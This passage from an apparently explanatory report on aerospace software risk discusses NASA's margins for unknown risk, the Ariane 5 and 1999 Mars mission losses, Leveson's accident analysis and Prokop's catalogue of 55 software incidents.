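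They attribute the similar rates to all four programmes' policy of removing each unknown or underappreciated risk as soon as its cause became apparent. This works only if a flight reveals the problem, investigators identify the cause, and engineers correct it without creating a new danger. Early rocket flights often revealed a problem through the loss of the rocket.

The Shuttle did not always meet these conditions. Several flights came back with eroded seals, yet NASA kept flying without properly fixing the problem. The curve implies that risk should have dropped by about 36% over the first 25 flights, but Hamlin found no appreciable improvement. The change to the foam later increased the risk. Flying more often doesn't reduce risk by itself, so the halving rate is best read as an average for programmes that investigate and fix their failures.

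### The suggested margins

NASA routinely keeps margins for cost, schedule and mass, but it had no such requirement for the probability of loss. Benjamin and colleagues suggested margins to add to the known risk before a new system begins operating. A margin of 4 means the unknown risk is four times the known risk, so the total is five times the known risk. If an assessment gives a known risk of 1 in 1,000, the total is 1 in 200. To meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the total, the assessed risk could be no more than 1 in 5,000.

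The conditions in the table depend partly on whether the design is novel. A design counts as novel here if it uses significantly new technology, combines existing technology in a new way, scales existing technology beyond what the designers understand, or links its parts so tightly that problems spread quickly between them.

| Margin | Total risk | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal to the known risk | The same or an equivalent system has completed at least 125 uses, and there are positive signs that its risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
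| About 1 | 2 times | Mild time pressure at most; safety comes before cost and schedule; management is inclusive; the design is not novel | Delta's first 75 flights |
| About 2 | 3 times | At least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule matter at least as much as safety; management tends to be hierarchical; the design is novel | Atlas's first 75 flights |
| About 2 | 3 times | Significant time pressure and a novel design, but safety comes first and management is inclusive | The Shuttle's first 75 flights, if NASA had given safety priority |
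| About 4 | 5 times | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety; management tends to be hierarchical; the design is novel | The Shuttle's first 75 flights, with looser support from reactors and human error |
| Up to 9 | Up to 10 times | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule matters much more than safety; management is highly hierarchical; the technology is new or goes well beyond what the designers understand | Soyuz's first 75 flights |

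The margins multiply the known risk because a good remedy often protects against more than one danger. After Columbia, for example, crews began inspecting the Shuttle's surface in orbit, which could reveal damage from micrometeoroids as well as foam. Work on known risks may therefore reduce unknown ones too, unless each remedy addresses only a single scenario.

The boundaries between the rows are rough. Atlas's conditions differ from those for a margin of 4 mainly in having moderate rather than significant time pressure, so reviewers could easily disagree about which applies. Delta also fits poorly, since it is the evidence for a margin of about 1 but its ratio of 1 implies a margin of 0. Benjamin and colleagues present the margins as indications of typical size and warn that they do not apply if the assessment deliberately leaves out potentially important risks.

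### Software's share of the risk

Orr cites Hamlin's estimates for software. On the first flight, the chance that a software error would destroy the vehicle during launch and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew was 1 in 600, or 2% of the total risk of 1 in 12. By the Shuttle's 133rd mission, the software risk was 1 in 4,400, again about 2% of the total, which was then 1 in 90. Both risks had fallen by a factor of about seven.

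The share was small partly because the rest of the vehicle was so dangerous. Even 1 in 600 was well over a hundred times the risk that NASA's managers had claimed for the whole Shuttle. Feynman still thought much better of the software than of the boosters or engines. In his appendix, he rated the software checking as "of the highest quality" and reported no sign that standards had slipped.

The risk assessment had also left out software. The hazards that Hamlin and colleagues list for the 2009 assessment include equipment failures, leaks and human errors, but not software errors. According to Orr, NASA added software after an analysis that Orr contributed to. By the 133rd mission, it was the sixth-largest risk. A large, well-reviewed assessment had thus omitted one of the leading risks, even though the software team had kept detailed records of potentially fatal errors.

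### How far to trust the ratios

Two losses in 135 flights are too few to estimate the Shuttle's risk precisely. If the risk had been the same on every flight, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. Hamlin and colleagues note that their estimate of 1 in 85 agrees well with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights. But they built the model after both accidents, knowing their causes, so this agreement is a weak test of how well the model could have predicted them.

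The ratios for rockets have a different weakness. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other analyses of the same launches gave significantly different early failure rates, some higher and some lower. They also drew on studies of how other machines became more reliable. Some hydro-mechanical devices started out with 12 times their eventual risk. The team assumed that better technology accounted for a factor of two, as it had for the Shuttle, which left a ratio of 6. For Army equipment, the same assumption reduced the ratio from 6 to 3.

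We can be fairly confident that assessments of new systems usually underestimate the risk of failure. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, also find that new rockets have failed much more often on early flights than assessments predicted. They explain that an assessment typically describes a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of the early problems. The size of the error is much less certain, and a factor of five is better treated as a typical value than as a constant.

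The ratios also apply to whole vehicles. Benjamin and colleagues changed only the figures for debris and rocket motors, so their calculation does not show whether 1 in 600 was a good estimate for software. Testing that estimate would require a record of losses caused by software, and the Shuttle had none. Applying the factor of five to software alone would mean assuming that people misjudge software risk about as badly as they misjudged the risks from foam and seals.

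### Later use at NASA

In its 2014 annual report, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that the actual risk of the new Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. It called for a "healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the limit. The second volume of the *NASA System Safety Handbook* (NASA, 2014), published that November, covers the same method. Benjamin and colleagues drew most of their paper from one of the handbook's chapters.

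Two years later, *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) examined a rocket that was due to carry astronauts. NASA required the chance of losing a crew during ascent to be no more than 1 in 1,000, and checked this with a risk assessment. Everett and Dezfuli called such a calculation "scant evidence" of the actual risk. They started instead from the rocket's record of 18 successes followed by a failure, and from the rates at which other rockets had become more reliable.

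This gave the next flight an expected reliability of 93.8%. If the escape system saved the crew in 80–90% of rocket failures, the risk to the crew would be between 1 in 81 and 1 in 160. Under the model, the rocket had only about a 6% chance of being reliable enough to meet the requirement by its 40th flight. Even with no further failures, the average forecast would not reach that level until flight 129.

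NASA still recommends an allowance for unknown risk. *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) covers it in a section and an appendix. In one example, a fictional mission may have at most a 10% chance of exceeding its budget. It has three main cost risks, and the planners assume that unknown risk adds 50% to the known risk, so they divide 10% by 3 × 1.5 and allow each known risk a probability of about 2.2%. This is a margin of 0.5 in the terms of the 2014 paper, far below the 4 suggested for a system like the Shuttle, although the example concerns money rather than lives.

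## Ariane 5, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander

Software never destroyed a Shuttle, but three uncrewed missions from the 1990s show how such a loss can happen. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in June 1996. NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in 1999, the Mars Climate Orbiter in September and the Mars Polar Lander in December. Engineers had checked the software involved to very different standards, so the three cases are not equally good evidence about heavily verified software.

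### Ariane 5's reused alignment code

An inertial reference system measures how a rocket is moving and which way it is pointing. Ariane 5 carried two, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. Their software was practically the same as that used on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

Part of this software aligned the system before launch, and its results were meaningless after liftoff. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry board, explains why it kept running. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating the normal alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept the code so that the two rockets would have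 the same software. As a result, the alignment function ran for about the first 40 seconds of each flight.

Leaving working code alone is often sensible. The Shuttle's Intelsat failure began with a well-meant correction, and the Ariane inquiry board presumed that the project wanted to avoid unnecessary changes.

The alignment function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program then converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. A larger value would raise an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program. Programmers can protect a conversion by adding code that handles values that are too large, but this uses processor time, and the project's target was to keep the computer's workload below 80%.

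Engineers therefore analysed every operation that could raise an exception. They found seven variables at risk, protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias. They reasoned that these three had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety. The project partners made this decision jointly, at several contractual levels.

The reasoning held on Ariane 4, where the horizontal bias could not reach the limit while the function was running. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the reference system's requirements, and the Lions report does not explain why. The source code contained no direct reference to the reasons for leaving the variables unprotected, and the volume of documents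 obscured the assumption from outside reviewers.

The failure took only a few seconds:

1. About 30 seconds after liftoff, the horizontal bias in the backup reference system grew too large for 16 bits, and the conversion raised an exception.
2. The specification required the system to shut down its processor after any exception, so the backup switched itself off.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active system did the same for the same reason.
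4. As it failed, the active system sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which used them as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters separated under the strain, and this triggered the self-destruct system.

The alignment function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

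Like the Shuttle's four primary computers, the two identical units protected against hardware failure but not against a shared design error. They had no separately written backup. The inquiry board found that the Ariane programme had prepared mainly for random hardware failures and had assumed that software was correct until shown otherwise. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

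### How thoroughly engineers had checked the Ariane software

The supplier rigorously tested the reference system under environmental conditions harsher than it expected on Ariane 5, but never ran it through the rocket's countdown and trajectory. It could have done this on the ground by feeding in artificial acceleration signals while a turntable rotated the unit. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. The requirements did not include the trajectory, so the supplier had no instruction to run one.

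The project also simulated many complete flights, using a good deal of real equipment. It had planned to include the real reference systems, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. The engineers believed that the supplier's tests had already qualified the units, that the test electronics would not be precise enough, and that only a model could simulate failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought the project had taken a definite risk by relying on separate qualification tests and experience with Ariane 4. After the accident, engineers ran the reference system's software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

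The reviews involved all the main partners and some outside experts. According to Lions, reviews in a programme of this size deal with thousands of problems, and this kind of design error is not easy to spot. But nobody fully analysed the limits of the alignment software or realised that the tests could not reveal them. The board recommended that future reviewers judge the substance of each argument instead of confirming that someone had done the checks.

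Ariane 5's code belongs in a reference class of heavily verified software. It had flown on Ariane 4, engineers had analysed its risky operations one by one, and the partners had reviewed it. But hardly any of this work dealt with the conditions of an Ariane 5 flight. Ariane 4's many successful flights could not be used to put an upper bound on the probability of this failure, because the horizontal bias could not reach its limit on any of them.

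### Mars Climate Orbiter's units error

The Mars Climate Orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its single solar array, so the wheels gradually built up too much momentum, and the spacecraft had to fire its thrusters to remove the excess. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's course slightly. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that managed the mission, had to include these changes in their calculations.

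NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a ground program that calculated the push from each thruster firing. The interface specification, which defines how two programs exchange data, required newton-seconds, but the program's output was in pound-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated every push by that factor.

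In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), Leveson reports an explanation from people who worked on Mars Climate Orbiter. The programmers had started with code from an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor. Its thruster equation correctly included the conversion factor of 4.45, but the number was buried in the equation with no obvious comment explaining it. The new orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so the programmers replaced the equation with the manufacturer's, which was in English units, and left out the conversion.

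The formal acceptance test missed the mistake because testers compared the program's output with hand-calculated values that contained the same error. They apparently did not use the interface specification.

The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, which increased the damage from the error. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft 180 degrees every day to cancel the build-up of momentum, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

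### The warnings that nobody followed up

For the first four months, format errors made the thruster files unusable, so the navigators estimated the effect of each firing themselves, using e-mails from the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics. They began using the corrected files in April 1999. Within a week, it was apparent that the figures underestimated the effect of the firings.

The size of the error was hard to see from Earth because navigators could directly measure only the spacecraft's motion towards or away from them, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The spacecraft's own computer also calculated the velocity changes, correctly and in metric units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know about this until long after launch. According to the board, an early comparison with the tracking data might have revealed the mistake.

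The navigators reported their concerns informally and tried to settle them by e-mail instead of entering them in the project's formal anomaly system. The operations project was running three Mars missions at once, and only the team lead and one other navigator handled the orbiter before its arrival. Thirty years of successful navigation at JPL had created a widespread belief that orbiting Mars was routine.

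As the spacecraft came closer to Mars, the navigators' estimates of its lowest altitude fell:

| Time of estimate | Lowest altitude |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, on 15 September | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

The orbiter could survive at an altitude of 80 km or higher. The team briefly discussed an extra course correction before arrival, but it had not prepared the procedures or agreed when to use them, and by then the spacecraft's automatic sequence left no time for one. On 23 September, the spacecraft passed behind Mars and controllers never heard from it again. It either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went into orbit around the Sun.

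Four days later, the navigators discussed the velocity figures with the spacecraft engineers. It took only two more days to find the units error. A similar conversation in April might have saved the mission. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), published the day after the discovery, attributed the loss to the failure to recognise and correct the error.

### Why the orbiter is not a case of heavily verified software

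NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program from end to end, and they could not establish that it had undergone independent verification and validation. According to Leveson, the developers later acknowledged that they had not recognised how important the program was and had given it less attention than the flight software. The team corrected the file problems in a hurry after launch, and its tests showed only that a file could move across the server, not that its contents were in the right format.

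This loss therefore counts as a mission lost through software, but not as a failure of heavily verified software. It offers slight support for verification, because the flight version of the same calculation, which engineers had checked more carefully, was correct. But one pair of programs is not much evidence, and the programmers may have written the flight version correctly the first time.

The case also shows a weakness in reserving the strictest checks for critical software, since someone has to decide which software is critical and may decide wrongly. The Shuttle programme made a similar misjudgement about the calculation that failed during the Intelsat rendezvous. A developer can truthfully claim that all the code it classed as critical has passed strict checks and still lose a mission through a program it did not class as critical.

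### Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal

The Mars Polar Lander used a parachute and then 12 small engines to slow its descent. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander could tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground.

Investigators believe that the landing failed as follows:

1. At an altitude of about 1,500 metres, the legs unfolded, and at least one sensor produced a brief false signal.
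2. The software recorded this signal as a touchdown.
3. At 40 metres, the software began to act on the sensor data and shut down the engines.
4. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.5.

Engineers knew that the sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The flight software was supposed to guard against a premature touchdown signal or a failed sensor. But the software requirements did not describe the signals from the unfolding legs, and the software designers did not allow for them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that none of the test plans called for checking that the software was immune to such signals.

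Leveson describes how this information got lost. The requirements for the whole spacecraft did not list the failures the protection was for, and a programmer or reviewer who knew the reason might have noticed the gap. The results of sensor tests did not reach everyone who needed them, and apparently nobody at the reviews of the engine-control software knew about the false signals. The designers also had the software start monitoring the sensors earlier than necessary, to avoid sudden changes in the computer's workload. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reported that a single extra line would have fixed the problem.

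### The test that nobody repeated

The project tested the unfolding of the legs before launch. As Warwick reported in *Flight International*, someone had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly for that test, so it did not reveal the false signals. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the full test, and Leveson could find no published reason why.

Leveson also warns against blaming every accident on poor testing. Once investigators know the cause, they can always think of a test that would have found it, but it is hard to show that anyone would have chosen that test beforehand. This objection is weaker for the lander, because engineers had chosen the right test but ran it with faulty wiring. It is also weaker for Ariane 5, because the project team had planned to include the real reference systems in its flight simulations but later decided against it.

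After the orbiter's loss, JPL had another chance to save the lander. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a team of more than 50 senior experts built a fault tree of ways the landing could fail, including a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. Lockheed Martin, which had also built the lander, then described the software's design and testing to the team, and this left them with no concerns. They finished their report two days before the landing.

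NASA's investigation board for the orbiter had also examined the lander in October 1999 and raised eight concerns. These included fuel that might freeze and engines that might interfere with one another, but none involved the touchdown sensors.

The 50 experts had identified the danger but accepted a mistaken argument that the software could handle it. The Ariane engineers had made a similar mistake when they listed the horizontal bias among the seven variables at risk and then left it unprotected. In NASA's terms, both were underappreciated risks rather than unknown ones. Checking the argument against a test or a trajectory could have helped either project, but a longer list of scenarios would not have.

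### Why the lander's cause is probable and not proved

The lander sent no data during its descent. The project had decided not to spend money on anything that did not directly help the spacecraft land, and managers at JPL and NASA headquarters had agreed. JPL's board later called this defensible for the project but not for the wider Mars programme, which needed to learn from a failure.

The board concluded that there was "little doubt" about the premature shutdown, but it could not rule out other causes. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists six other plausible causes. For example, the lander might have come down on ground where it could not survive, the parachute might have touched it after landing, a tiny meteoroid might have damaged the heat shield, or a shift in the lander's balance might have caused a loss of control. Searches of more than 300 square kilometres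 in orbital photographs found no conclusive sign of the lander or its parachute.

Mars Polar Lander's sensors were known to produce false signals, and its software had no adequate defence against them. This was definitely a serious residual software defect, but it is only the probable cause of the loss.

### How much checking the lander's software had received

The lander's flight software went through fairly thorough review and testing. According to JPL, the team held peer reviews after defining the requirements, finishing the design, writing the code and preparing the unit test plan. The software then went through unit tests, integration tests and laboratory simulations of complete mission sequences. Where practical, engineers also tested it on the lander itself and used the results to improve the simulation.

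The same process missed another serious error. If the lander's radio receiver failed, the software was meant to switch to a spare after a set time without commands from Earth. After landing, however, it skipped this check unless it had already received a new command, which a broken receiver could not deliver. A second mistake would also have prevented the switch, because the 24-hour timer restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep, and the lander never stayed awake that long.

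Minutes showed that the reviews had been well attended, but the reviewers read the code without diagrams of its logic, which made such errors hard to see. Several tests covered the change from landing to surface operations, but in each one the testers sent new commands after touchdown, which removed the condition that would have exposed the fault. The error would not necessarily have ended the mission, because a stored sequence might have switched receivers a few days later.

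The project was also short of people and money. NASA spent about as much to develop and launch the orbiter and lander together as it had on the Mars Pathfinder lander alone. Many important technical areas each depended on one person. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80.

The lander belongs in a reference class of verified flight software, but it is a poor match for the Shuttle's primary software, which had a large separate team of testers. The lander's documented process included most of the right steps, but the people doing them had little time and few colleagues to question their work. A developer who cites a similar list of completed checks should start from a prior closer to the lander's than to the Shuttle's, unless there is evidence of how well people did the checks.

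### Leveson's analysis of five accidents

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared these three losses with two other accidents. In April 1999 a Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong number into the upper stage's software. In June 1998 controllers made mistakes when changing the control procedures for SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun, and lost contact with it for about four months.

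The Titan accident shows a limit of independent verification. An independent contractor tested the software, but with default values instead of the numbers loaded for the flight. Shortly before launch, an engineer at the site noticed strange readings from the rocket's software and left the developers a voice message. They never spoke to the engineer directly, and the launch went ahead.

Leveson found overconfidence, unclear responsibility and poor communication in most of the accidents. In all except the Climate Orbiter's, the spacecraft or rocket was also running software it did not need at the time. Leveson looked only at accidents, but successful missions may have had similar problems. Several Shuttles, for example, flew safely with potentially fatal errors in dormant code. The comparison therefore cannot show how much any of these problems raises the chance of a loss.

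Leveson's main claim is that the software in these accidents did what its designers intended and its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Leveson cautiously makes an exception only for Titan. If the claim is right, checking code against requirements more carefully would not have prevented the other four accidents. The three main cases support the claim to different degrees.

Ariane 5 is a good example of a case where verification succeeded but validation failed. The requirements left out the new trajectory and specified that the processor should shut down after any exception. The supplier followed them, and the software caused the loss of the rocket.

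Mars Climate Orbiter does not fit the argument, because its software broke a written requirement. NASA's board and the developers agree that the interface specification required metric units. Leveson mentions a claim by the writer James Oberg that JPL had never specified the units, which would make the case fit, but the board's finding and the developers' account both count against his claim. A simple check of the file against its specification would have found the error.

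**Mars Polar Lander fits in part.** The code met the detailed software requirements, which did not mention the false signals, but it did not meet the broader requirement to guard against a premature touchdown signal. Engineers made the error when they turned the requirements for the whole spacecraft into requirements for the software.

The claim is therefore too broad for these cases, though it fits the two in which engineers had checked the software more carefully. This pattern is expected if verification works, because verification removes the errors it can detect and leaves mistakes in the requirements. Two cases are too few to establish the pattern. Leveson also cites a study by Lutz of 387 errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft software. The potentially hazardous errors came mostly from wrong or missing requirements and from misunderstandings about how the software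 connected to the rest of the spacecraft. The orbiter's units error resembles the second kind.

Leveson goes further, arguing that safe use of software in one environment provides no information about its safety in another, which is also too strong. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence for any part of the code that faced the same conditions on both rockets, but no evidence about how the code would handle a velocity that Ariane 4 never reached. Someone had to compare the two rockets to know which parts faced the same conditions.

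### What the investigations left out

Leveson complains that investigators often blamed software without closely examining how people had developed it. The Ariane report supports this, since it explains the failure almost line by line but not how the reviews worked or why the partners left out the trajectory. The orbiter report has much more about staffing and communication, but the developers, not the board, explained the missing conversion factor. The board did have an urgent reason to concentrate on operations, because the lander was due to arrive about three weeks after the board published its findings.

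The complaint is less fair to the lander's investigators, who described the software process and listed the checks that had failed. But they judged the process "adequate and appropriate" even though it had missed two serious errors. Leveson objects to such verdicts, and her objection seems justified here.

These gaps make it harder to use accidents as a reference class. A reader may learn which instruction failed without learning how many people reviewed it, how long they spent or what they asked. Two projects may both report a completed code review even if one took an afternoon and the other took months.

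The three losses also don't establish a failure rate, because that would require a count of comparable software that worked. The count would have to treat each program separately, since one mission can include both a failure and a success. The orbiter's ground program failed, but its flight software worked normally until contact ended. Software that seems to work can also contain defects. Investigators found the lander's receiver error only because they were looking for reasons it had gone silent.

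## Fifty-five aerospace software incidents

A few well-investigated losses can show how a spacecraft fails, but finding the most common kinds of error requires a longer list. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Two NASA teams collected them over two years from mission archives, aviation reports, books, journals and websites.

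### How NASA chose the incidents

An incident qualified if software behaved unexpectedly, someone could in hindsight have written it differently, and the result was serious, such as a death, a lost mission, lost time or money, or a close call. Software did not have to be the root cause, and Prokop accepts that in all 55 cases it arguably did exactly what it was programmed to do.

The list covers 31 spacecraft, 8 launch vehicles, 8 aircraft and 2 missiles. The other six incidents come from outside aerospace and include the lethal doses that the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients in the 1980s and Facebook's worldwide outage in 2021. Seven of the 55 incidents killed people, 19 destroyed a vehicle or mission, eight ended a mission early and 12 were close calls.

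Prokop did not examine why people wrote the software as they did, and left that for later study. Her table also does not record how thoroughly each program had been checked, so Ariane 5's heavily reviewed code and the Mars Climate Orbiter's barely tested ground program each count as one incident. The list can therefore be used to study how software fails, but not to measure how much difference verification makes.

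### The questions and the answers

For each incident, the teams asked whether the software had produced wrong output or stopped, and whether a restart would have cleared the problem. They also asked whether extra code could have prevented the incident, and whether the error began in the program's logic, its stored data, a sensor reading or an operator's command. They identified conventional programming errors, such as typing mistakes and badly timed tasks. Finally, they judged whether the project could have foreseen the problem with reasonable effort, and called it an "unknown-unknown" if not.

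The table compares the full list with two others. The middle column uses Prokop's answers for spacecraft and launch vehicles only. The last column comes from an earlier version of the list, with 47 incidents, in Prokop's *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023).

| Finding | All 55 incidents | The 39 in spaceflight | Earlier list of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, not silence | 47 (85%) | 36 (92%) | 87% |
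| Missing code | 22 (40%) | 14 (36%) | 30% |
| Unknown-unknown | 9 (16%) | 4 (10%) | 20% |
| Conventional programming error | 10 (18%) | 5 (13%) | Not a category |
| Error in code or logic | 32 (58%) | 24 (62%) | 62% |
| Error in stored data | 9 (16%) | 7 (18%) | 13% |
| Error in sensor or operator input | 14 (25%) | 8 (21%) | 25% |

Prokop gives the share of conventional programming errors as 16% in her summary but 18% in her table and conclusions. The share of incidents involving missing code changed much more between the two versions, with the count rising from about 14 to 22. The eight new incidents could explain the increase only if all of them involved missing code, so the teams probably changed some of their earlier answers too.

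### Where another reviewer might disagree

Prokop describes several of these judgements as subjective, and calls the one about unknown-unknowns "highly subjective". Some of the individual answers are debatable:

- The teams did not count Ariane 5 as a case of missing code, although a few lines to handle values that were too large would have protected the conversion that failed.
- They counted the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software responded to a faulty sensor, as unknown-unknowns. But a faulty sensor is a standard off-nominal case, and they judged the loss of a lunar lander after a problem with its altitude data to be foreseeable.
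- They recorded the SOHO solar observatory as a lost mission, although controllers later recovered it.

Each incident accounts for nearly two percentage points, so reclassifying five would change a result by nine points. The finding that software usually fails by producing wrong output would easily hold after such a change. The 16% figure for unknown-unknowns is much less secure, and five of the nine incidents behind it involved aircraft. That figure may also be too low, because hindsight makes dangers look easier to foresee than they were.

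### Wrong output and restarts

A computer that stops responding is fairly easy to detect, because a simple timer can raise the alarm when the expected signal does not arrive. Wrong output is harder to catch because the computer still appears to be working, so a person or another system has to recognise that its actions make no sense.

Prokop's teams judged that a restart would have cleared only four of the 55 problems. Three were among the eight cases where software had gone silent. The fourth was the Patriot missile system's rounding error, which grew the longer the system ran.

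Restarting a computer can fail when the cause of the fault remains, as happened on the Mars rover Spirit. In January 2004, less than three weeks after landing, the rover's file system used up too much memory and the computer restarted. The problem recurred after each restart, so the computer kept resetting and drained the battery. Engineers saved the rover with a restricted operating mode that its designers had included for emergencies. Lutz notes in *Software Engineering for Space Exploration* that a test would have had to run for more than 11 Martian days to reveal the fault, which was impractical.

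Restarts may clear a larger share of everyday faults than the four in 55 on this list, because a fault that a restart fixes quickly may never cause an incident serious enough to be listed. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) studied faults in the onboard software of 18 missions and separated those that testers can easily isolate from "Mandelbugs", which seem to behave chaotically and may disappear on a second try. *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers* (Chillarege, 2011) estimated in a separate case study that roughly 20–40% of bugs were Mandelbugs.

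Spirit also complicates Prokop's finding that no incident came from an operating system, compiler, programming language or development tool. The FAA's *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Software and Computing System Safety* (2006) traces the rover's problem to wrong settings in two operating-system modules. Lutz blames an error in an off-the-shelf file module, made worse by two wrong settings. Prokop classed the problem as an error in stored data. All three accounts are compatible, but Prokop's finding depends on treating an operating system's settings as separate from the operating system.

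### Missing code and backups

Missing code is hard to find by testing against the requirements. In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop doubts that anyone would normally write a requirement about the date line, and suggests a realistic test might have been a better way to find the error. She recommends reserving part of every test campaign for off-nominal cases and unexpected inputs, and using real sensors instead of simulated ones.

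A backup program may be missing the same code as the primary program. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs followed one specification. The programs failed together much more often than independent errors would have caused. The Shuttle's backup software had this weakness because it shared its requirements with the primary software. Prokop concludes that a backup should start from different requirements and have its own tests, and that using a different programming language matters less.

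### Errors found during testing

Prokop's list contains only errors that escaped every check. Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), the study of Voyager and Galileo that Leveson cited, covers errors that testers caught at a late stage, before launch. Of these 387 errors, 209 (54%) could have had significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo.

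Lutz traced each software fault to the human mistake behind it, and then to the process weakness that made the mistake more likely. In about half of the safety-related faults, the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. In others it left out a necessary step, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. Faults caused by wrong values in conditions and limits were especially likely to be safety-related, at 73%.

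Dangerous faults in the connections between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the software developers and other teams, rather than within a team. Nearly half of the dangerous errors in which people failed to recognise a requirement involved one that nobody had written down. An article published by NASA (2013) describes a similar result from an engineering team's review of its own work. Most of the 130 root causes the team found were misunderstandings of a function or interface rather than coding errors.

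Lutz and Prokop sorted errors differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But both found that simple coding mistakes were a small share of the errors, even though Lutz studied errors that testing had caught and Prokop studied errors that it had missed.

### Anomalies in flight

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined 189 reports of critical post-launch anomalies on seven JPL spacecraft. An anomaly was any behaviour that surprised the operators, so a report did not necessarily indicate a software defect. Engineers responded to 44 of the 189 by changing the flight software, and to most of the rest by changing procedures, ground software or documents.

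Of those 44 changes, 15 altered only the code and nine corrected the design. Eleven added a new requirement. Four of the eleven made up for failed or limited hardware, and seven dealt with rare events. In one of the seven, both copies of a unit failed, which overfilled a message queue and made the computer restart. In another, drifting debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, so it could not determine which way it was pointing.

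None of the eleven corrected a requirement that had been wrong from the start. Lutz and Mikulski take this as a sign that testing removes incorrect requirements fairly well. The remaining gaps involved subtle or unlikely situations, and Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how a better development process could have prevented them.

In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) compared flight-software anomalies found in tests of the twin Mars rovers launched in 2003 with those found in flight on seven other spacecraft. Of the 218 test anomalies, 46 (21%) revealed a missing or incomplete requirement, as did 11 of the 44 in-flight anomalies (25%). If testing were especially good at exposing missing requirements, they should make up a smaller share of the problems that remain in flight. These figures show no such drop, though the samples are too small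 and too different to settle the point.

The rovers' testers also wrote reports about software that was working correctly. Engineers closed 64 reports without changing anything, and 26 of these involved a misunderstanding that could have happened again during the mission. For example, one tester thought that a data channel showed a counter's current value, when it showed the highest value so far. Because operators could make the same mistakes, Lutz and Mikulski recommend improving the documentation or training even when the software needs no correction.

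### Why the list gives no failure rate

Prokop's list, like the three losses of the 1990s, leaves out successful missions, so it can't give a failure rate. Fifty-five incidents among 500 missions would be a much higher rate than 55 among 50,000. The list has no incidents from the 1970s, nine from the 2010s and nine from 2020–2023. This increase doesn't show that software has become less reliable, because records may be better now and there is much more software to fail. Lutz reports that the amount of code on NASA missions grew about tenfold every ten years between 1968 and 2005.

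The list is also incomplete. The FAA's guide, which does not claim to be comprehensive either, describes at least six accidents that are missing from the list. One is the 1998 failure of a Ukrainian Zenit rocket carrying 12 satellites. Two of the rocket's three flight computers shut down, most likely because of a computer or software fault.

Even a complete count would apply only to similar missions. As the FAA points out, software does not wear out and most of its faults are systematic, so a change of mission can change the failure rate completely.

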